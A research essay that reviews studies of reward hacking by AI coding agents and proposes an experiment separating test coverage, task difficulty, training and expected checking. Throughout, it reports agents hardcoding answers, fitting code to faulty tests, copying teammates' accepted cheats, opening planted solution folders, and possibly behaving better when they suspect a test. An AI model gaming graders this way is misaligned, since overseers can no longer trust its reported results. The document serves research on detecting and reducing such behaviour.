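METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. That would make the function easier to get around, and could also lead the model to think about doing so. In the exploit-rate formula, visible scoring code could raise both w and e, the chance of finding a loophole.

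However, METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the agent software differed, so mismatch could explain part of the gap. METR also read every run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where it had found hacking among the high scores, but relied on an AI monitor to pick out suspicious HCAST runs, so it may have missed more cases in HCAST. The comparison suggests that seeing the scoring code matters, but a proper test would compare runs on the same tasks with the code visible and hidden.

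### What teammates got away with

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so they can also learn from teammates what the grader accepts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench* with one wrong test. Their instructions prohibited special-casing and allowed them to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

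In Vaid's experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of submissions and told them the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

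The comparison between 94% and 4% has a weakness, because teammates worked on the same problem. If a problem was unusually tempting, both the first agent and its teammates were more likely to cheat. Later experiments avoided this by planting the record. The table shows results from several of them, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no statement about acceptance | 6% |
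| Empty record, statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| Teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| Teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |

The statement about acceptance accounts for much of the increase by itself. The agents in the first row worked in teams and those in the second worked alone, but working alone is unlikely to have raised the rate, since lone agents without the statement seldom cheated. A single accepted cheat also made other models cheat more. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

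Neither difficulty nor coverage can explain these changes, because the problems and tests were the same. But a teammate's cheat gives an agent a working method as well as a sign of what is acceptable. Many agents copied cheats that the record showed as rejected, which suggests the method matters. The method can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Vaid compared identical cheats with different labels, agents copied the ones labeled accepted much more often.

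Agents also cheated more after seeing honest work fail. When the record listed six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the incorrect test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The record contained no cheat to copy, so the agents seem to have responded to evidence that honest work would not pass. This resembles mismatch, except that the agents learned from others' failures instead of their own.

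Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate warned the other agents about the wrong test, 20% of them cheated if the record showed a different teammate's cheat with no label, but 82% did if the label said that cheat was accepted. The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. The habit largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

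About 80% of the agents in the study were GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task had the same kind of fault. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model, never cheated. In all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported that the test was wrong.

Teammates had much less influence in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), which placed agents from seven models in 420 teams. In each team, a scripted teammate admitted to cheating, said it had honestly reported that the test was wrong, or stayed silent. The agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the admission, 55.7% after the honest message and 62.9% when the teammate was silent.

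These averages understate the effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cheated in 78% of runs with a silent teammate, 98% after the admission and 45% after the honest message. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did, so the admission made little difference to their rates. Timing also mattered, because 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already fitted their code to the wrong test before the teammate spoke.

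The design of Ozer and colleagues' experiment probably explains much of the difference from Vaid's results. They gave each agent a different task, so it could not copy its teammate's code. They also told every agent from the start that its task would be accepted when all the tests passed. In Vaid's experiments, a similar statement sharply raised cheating even with an empty record, so Ozer's agents may already have had most of the encouragement they needed to cheat.

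Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures with a shared library. The cheating began once the agents reached harder conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through the library in 27 minutes. Difficulty may have prompted the first exploit, while the shared library let other agents use it without finding it themselves. But this was a single case with no comparison group.

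### Two effects of an added test

Better test coverage can reduce cheating by rejecting wrong programs and by changing what the agent expects to be checked. For example, testing a median function on an even-length list rejects a program that returns the middle entry. The test may also lead the agent to expect closer checking in general and discourage it from using a table of memorised answers, even though such a table could still pass.

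The two effects show up differently in the results. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent finds a loophole in 100 runs and would normally use it in 50 of them. New tests would reject 40% of the programs that use it, and knowing about the tests would stop the agent from cheating in half of the 50 runs.

| Change | Runs with cheating | Cheats that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Tests added, agent not told | 50 | 30 |
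| Agent told of new tests, none added | 25 | 25 |
| Tests added, agent told | 25 | 15 |

Secret tests reduce the number of cheats that pass but not the number of attempts. Announcing a test reduces both, even if the test does not exist. The notice about the dashboard test worked this way, since the model changed its decision before any new test had run.

Visible tests can also make reward hacking easier by showing the agent what they don't check. The agent can then choose an exploit the tests will miss, as gpt-oss-120b did when it invented entries for the log. If the instructions also say that passing the visible tests is enough, the agent has little reason to expect any further check. Held-out tests that the agent knows about but can't read don't show it which behaviour they leave out.

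Zhao and colleagues' coverage experiment could have produced both effects, because the agents saw the fuller tests and could also have inferred that someone cared about combinations of features. For the database task, that inference probably mattered less than seeing the tests. The failure they describe there seems to have been an honest mistake, and expecting a stricter check doesn't help an agent fix an error it hasn't noticed.

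## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Zhao and colleagues changed the visible tests but did not measure how hard each task was for the agent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* changed the difficulty of games that have no test suite. Neither can show whether fuller tests work as well on hard tasks as on easy ones, because that requires changing test coverage and difficulty in the same experiment.

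Studies of difficulty also tend to use proxies for it. Zhao and colleagues used the length of the reference program, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used tool calls, Gui used the spread of rewards, and Roth and colleagues used solving time. All of these describe the task more than a particular model's chance of completing it.

### Measuring difficulty for each model

The same task can be easy for one model and impossible for another. *GameSWE* (2026) tested seven models on writing modifications for 12 video games. GPT-6 Astra completed every task for Minecraft and none for Palworld, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 40% of the Palworld tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) grouped tasks by how many agents had solved them, and warns that a different set of agents could change the groups.

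The honest solve rate avoids this problem, but researchers have to measure it in runs where cheating is impossible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses a similar measure, the hack-free win rate, which counts only the games in which the model did not hack. This rate can overstate the honest solve rate because it leaves out games that the model hacked and would otherwise have lost. For example, if a model would honestly win 40 of 100 games and hacks in half of the 60 it would lose, its hack-free win rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

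A better experiment would begin with a calibration version of every task. This version has no answers the agent can reach, a grader outside the agent's environment, and test inputs that change on every run, so a table of memorised answers is useless. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions during training, including grading patches in a separate environment and deleting later changes from the project's history. Researchers would also need to try to hack the calibration tasks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models told to look for shortcuts hacked 22% of 1,860 existing terminal tasks without seeing the grader's code.

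The researchers would then choose three groups of tasks for each model, with honest solve rates of about 80%, 40% and 5%. The hardest group's rate should be above zero, because a task that nobody solves may be broken. Beam's developers used AI judges to check such tasks for unclear requirements and grading faults, but one honest success shows directly that a solution exists.

Solve rates are noisy even after many attempts. *OpenGameEval* (2026) gave models 16 attempts at each task and notes that two identical models can fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. With 16 attempts, the standard error for a task with a 40% solve rate is 12 percentage points, and a model with a 5% solve rate on a task has a 44% chance of failing every attempt. Choosing tasks by a noisy score also favours tasks with lucky or unlucky results, so the researchers should estimate the chosen tasks' solve rates only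 from new attempts.

### Twelve conditions

Each model would work under every combination of three settings:

- **Honest solve rate:** about 80%, 40% or 5%.
- **Visible tests:** a narrow set that checks features one at a time on ordinary inputs, or a full set that also checks edge cases and combinations.
- **Planted loophole:** a folder containing the reference solution, present or absent.

The experiment has 12 conditions. All the tests are correct, and the held-out tests never change. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) shows that crossed experiments of this size are practical for coding agents. It tested how attacks hidden in a code repository affect Codex, with 48 conditions and 40 runs in each.

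The researchers should count runs in which the agent deliberately fits its program to the visible tests, as well as runs in which it opens the folder. Counting only the second kind would not test the coverage explanation fairly, because a copied reference solution passes any number of correct tests, whereas fitting a program to the tests is harder with the full set. If coverage is the cause, the full set should reduce fitting without leading more agents to open the folder. If mismatch is the cause, agents that can no longer fit their programs to the tests should open the folder instead, and the total number of exploits should hardly change.

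Each run needs two separate records, one for whether the agent used an exploit and one for whether its program passed the held-out tests.

| | Passes held-out tests | Fails held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| **No exploit** | Honest success | Honest failure |
| **Exploit** | Copied solution, or an exploit the agent didn't need | Exploit in place of the work |

The visible score can't replace these records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that reward depends only on the total share of accepted answers, so it can rise while correctness falls. Held-out tests can't reliably identify exploits either. On EvilGenie's sound problems, Gabor and colleagues list three runs in which Claude Code hardcoded answers, and two of them also failed the visible tests. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

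### What each explanation predicts

A logistic regression can estimate the effects together. For the conditions with the folder, it is

log(P / (1 − P)) = aⱼ + b₁M + b₂C + b₃MC + uₖ.

P is the probability that a run contains an exploit. M is mismatch, measured as the drop in honest solve rate from the easiest group, so it is 0, 0.40 or 0.75. C is 0 for narrow tests and 1 for full ones. The term aⱼ is model j's log-odds of an exploit on the easiest tasks with narrow tests. The term uₖ allows exploits to be more likely on some tasks than on others. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) used a similar task term so that its conclusions would apply beyond the five tasks it tested.

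The coverage and expected-checking explanations both predict that full tests reduce cheating. To tell them apart, the experiment needs an extra condition at each level of difficulty, in which the agent sees only the narrow tests but reads a notice that its work must also pass the full set. The notice changes what the agent expects without showing it any new tests.

| Explanation | Mismatch (b₁) | Full tests (b₂) | Interaction (b₃) | Model terms (aⱼ) | Notice alone |
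|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Near zero | Negative | Near zero | Similar | No effect |
| Mismatch | Positive | Near zero | Near zero | Similar | No effect |
| Training | Near zero, or positive if training rewarded cheating mostly on hard tasks | Near zero | Near zero | Very different | Little effect |
| Expected checking | Near zero | Negative | Near zero | Different if models expect different checks | Fewer exploits |

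Each prediction assumes that only one explanation is true, but the real result could easily be a mixture. If fuller tests help less on harder tasks, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, b₂ would be negative and b₃ positive. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), a study of prompts for code generation, also included every interaction between prompt, model and difficulty. Doing the same here would show whether mismatch affects some models more than others.

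The inability version of mismatch makes a more exact prediction. Under the simple formula for the exploit rate, if only the need for a loophole changes, the cheating rate should be proportional to the honest failure rate, which is 20%, 60% and 95% in the three groups. A model that cheats in 4% of runs on the easiest group should then cheat in 12% on the middle group and 19% on the hardest. A steeper rise would suggest that the model also becomes more willing to cheat, or better at finding the loophole, on harder tasks.

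### Different models at the same honest solve rate

Comparing models on tasks that each model solves 40% of the time would remove most of the difference in how often they need an exploit to pass. If their exploit rates are still far apart, a mismatch between task difficulty and model capability can't be the reason. Impossible tasks already allow this comparison at a solve rate of zero, but models may behave differently on tasks they can sometimes solve.

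The researchers should match the models task by task where possible. *OpenGameEval* found that two models with overall scores a tenth of a point apart differed in which tasks they solved nearly as much as two models ten points apart. On some tasks, one model will succeed 80% of the time and another 5%. These tasks are especially useful because they show the effect of mismatch while the task, its tests and its loophole stay the same.

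Models also differ in how well they find loopholes. Telling every agent where the folder is would remove most of this difference, so the model terms would mainly reflect willingness to cheat.

### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Testing one model before and after RL shows whether training changed its behaviour, but the same tasks will usually be easier for it afterwards, which can hide a change. Suppose the model solves 40% of a set of tasks before RL and 70% after, and cheats in 6% of runs both times. The share of runs that would fail honestly has halved, from 60% to 30%, so under the simple formula the model has become twice as likely to cheat when it would otherwise fail. The researchers would have to choose new tasks that the trained model solves 80%, 40% and 5% of the time.

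Experimenters should also train two copies of the model, one with loopholes in its training tasks and one without, as in *Steering RL Training*, the LeetCode experiment. Both copies learn to program, but only the first can earn reward by cheating. If it cheats more than the second at every honest solve rate, training has given it a general habit of cheating. If it cheats more only on the hardest group of tasks, training has taught it to cheat when it is stuck.

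*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes close to part of this design. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b with RL on coding tasks with loopholes, then measured hacking on *ImpossibleBench* tasks not used in training. They separately measured performance on the original tasks without loopholes, so that they would not mistake a change in ability for a change in cheating. Teaching some versions a set of rules or values before RL did not prevent reward hacking. However, impossible tasks can't show whether reward hacking depends on difficulty.

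The experiment would need more than one model family, because families differ in how readily they learn to reward hack, as EleutherAI found with Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

### How many runs it would take

Suppose the true exploit rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

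runs. Telling 2% from 5% takes about 585 runs per group, and telling 10% from 20% takes about 200. The table applies the formula to published experiments. Its last column gives the lowest rate that each could reliably distinguish from 10%, if the runs were independent.

| Experiment | Runs per cell | Rate it could tell from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, difficulty levels | 10 | About 60% |
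| *Beyond the Payload* | 40 | 35% |
| Roth and colleagues | 85 to 89 | 26% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | About 240 | 19% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, SWE-bench tasks | 349 | 17% |

These experiments can still detect smaller effects by combining cells, but they provide little evidence about a single model under a single condition. *Why do models task game*, the source of the dashboard experiment, describes its test of blocking one of the model's thoughts as underpowered. Confirming a difference of the size observed would take about 230 continuations per group.

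Detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting a simple difference. Suppose full tests cut the exploit rate from 20% to 10% on tasks the model can do, but leave it at 20% on tasks it can't. Detecting that the effect differs between the two kinds of task takes about 450 runs in each of the four conditions, compared with 200 per group to detect the drop from 20% to 10% alone.

Repeated runs on one task also add less information than runs on new tasks, because their results tend to be similar. If the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.1, getting as much information as 585 independent runs provide takes about 1,110 runs at ten per task, or 640 at two per task. This matters most when comparing difficulty groups, which usually contain different tasks. Comparisons of narrow and full tests use the same tasks on both sides, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out.

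Testing five models, with 600 runs per model in each of the 12 conditions, would take 36,000 runs, not counting calibration or the extra notice. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs, and at that price the experiment would cost about $40,000. At the roughly $19 per run that Zhao and colleagues spent on SpecBench, it would cost nearly $700,000. Short tasks are therefore the practical choice, although the results might not carry over to large programs.

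### Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench as a starting point

Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench (Roth et al., August 2026) is probably the best existing base for the experiment. The benchmark plants a folder containing the solution and tests in each of 89 terminal tasks and automatically detects any use of it. A script can convert other tasks in the same format.

Roth and colleagues ran five agents on every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows how often each agent opened the files.

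| Model | No warning | General warning about vulnerabilities | Warning about an information leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

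For four of the models, even the general warning roughly halved the rate, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated the behaviour. Gemini's rate rose after the general warning, but the increase could be due to chance, because each cell had fewer than 90 runs.

The general warning would suit the crossed experiment best. The more specific instructions leave too little cheating to study in most models, and without any warning it is unclear whether opening the folder is wrong. Roth and colleagues say the note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note's published text only says what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so, and offered to redo the task without them. The software counts this as a hack. It also misses any exploit that doesn't involve the folder, so the rates are a lower bound on reward hacking in general.

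The benchmark would need several changes. It does not vary the visible tests, and it groups tasks by difficulty using solving times averaged over all the models. Each agent also attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, which is too few to estimate a solve rate. The original Terminal Bench could supply the version without the folder, after an audit for other loopholes.

The experiment should also remove the tests from the folder. An agent that opens them learns what the grader checks, so the loophole also changes the coverage of the tests the agent can see. That overlap would affect most of the data, since agents opened the tests in 339 of the 359 runs with a hack and the solution in only 222.

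A single kind of loophole is also a poor measure of a model's general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks, and all four hacked 78% to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted folder most often but hacked *ImpossibleBench* least. The crossed experiment should therefore repeat at least some conditions with a different loophole before anyone concludes which models are more willing to cheat.

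### Remaining confounds

Harder tasks take longer, which gives an agent more time to come across the folder, even if difficulty doesn't affect its willingness to open it. Telling every agent where the folder is would reduce this problem, and so would comparing the chance of an exploit per step instead of per run.

The honest solve rate also doesn't measure effort. The researchers should record the length of successful honest runs and include both short and long tasks in the 80% group. If agents cheat mostly on the long tasks, the effort version of mismatch is right even if b₁ is close to zero.

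Full tests give the agent better feedback, which could raise the honest solve rate. Cheating might then fall because the task is easier, not because the tests reject more wrong programs. Researchers can check for this in the conditions without the folder, where the same tasks appear with both sets of tests. The calibration tasks should also come with both sets, so that they can use the right solve rate for each condition.

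Finally, a model may notice that it is in an experiment. In *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek V4 Pro never mentioned this in 101 runs of the dashboard task, but a model can suspect an experiment without writing that down. A folder of answers also looks more like bait than a disabled test does. If stronger models recognise the bait more often, they will open the folder less often and appear more honest than they are. Leaving the answer somewhere more ordinary, such as the project's history, would help to check for this, because a model that avoids only the obvious folder is probably reacting to the experiment.
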